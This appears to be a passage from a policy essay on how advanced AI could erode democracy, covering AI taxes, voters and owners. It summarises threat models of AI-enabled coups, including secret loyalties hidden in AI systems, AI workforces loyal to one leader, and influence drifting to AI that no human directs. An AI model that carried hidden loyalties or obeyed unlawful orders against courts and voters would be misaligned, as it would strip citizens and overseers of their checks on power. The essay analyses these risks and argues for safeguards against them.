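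Taxing AI would pay for the proposed compensation, but a government that relied on AI taxes would depend less on its citizens, which is the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Giving every citizen a legal right to a fixed share of the revenue might help, because the government would then have to publicly change a popular law to keep the money.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who suddenly seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They warn that leaders could build AI workforces that are loyal to them personally, that someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that others rely on, and that a few people could get exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as planning and cyberattack.

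Soldiers who are reluctant to follow orders can make it harder for a leader to seize power. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many soldiers were slow to act against the people gathered there, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. Troops that carried out every order might have cleared the building before the vote.

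The two accounts differ on who would gain control. In a coup, a particular person or group takes control, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that influence will pass to AI systems that no human directs, which would not be authoritarian control by anyone. Either could happen without votes for an authoritarian party, but only if AI can replace people across most of the economy, the civil service and the security forces. That would be a far larger change than the drop in hiring of young workers so far.

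### What would voters and owners still have?

People who lose their jobs to AI would still have the right to vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensions because pensioners vote. If displaced workers voted as reliably, parties would have a strong reason to court them. But some displaced workers would stop voting, as people in severe hardship often do.

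Pensioners' power, however, depends on officials counting the votes honestly, judges ruling against governments that cheat, and soldiers accepting the result. If AI systems under the president's command did this work, the president might stay in office after losing an election. So the reply is strong only while people still run these institutions. How governments automate their own staff's work may therefore matter more for democracy than how many office jobs companies cut. Requiring AI systems in government to refuse unlawful orders, and having auditors outside the executive check that they do, would preserve some of the protection that human officials now provide.

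The other reply is that owners of AI still depend on law. A company's claim to its models rests on contracts, patents, trade secrets and the courts that enforce them, so a ruler who can ignore the courts can take the company. This gives owners a strong reason to want limits on the executive. Anthropic's lawsuits are an example of a company defending those limits in its own interest. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former judges and retired military officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

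Owners may still prefer a ruler who protects them to a legislature that taxes them, especially if voters are demanding large transfers. Each company might also hope to be favored while its rivals suffer, which would make it hard for companies to stay united. Hegseth applied this kind of pressure when he told Anthropic that other vendors had accepted what it would not. An owner whose AI could provide its own security, as in Davidson et al.'s scenarios, would also need courts less.

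Both replies depend on timing. Voters, workers and courts have the most influence while companies and governments still need people, but job losses are small then and few voters care about AI. By the time layoffs are large enough to make AI a leading issue, some of that influence may be gone. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes early for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to protecting regulators from dismissal and limiting what police may do with AI.
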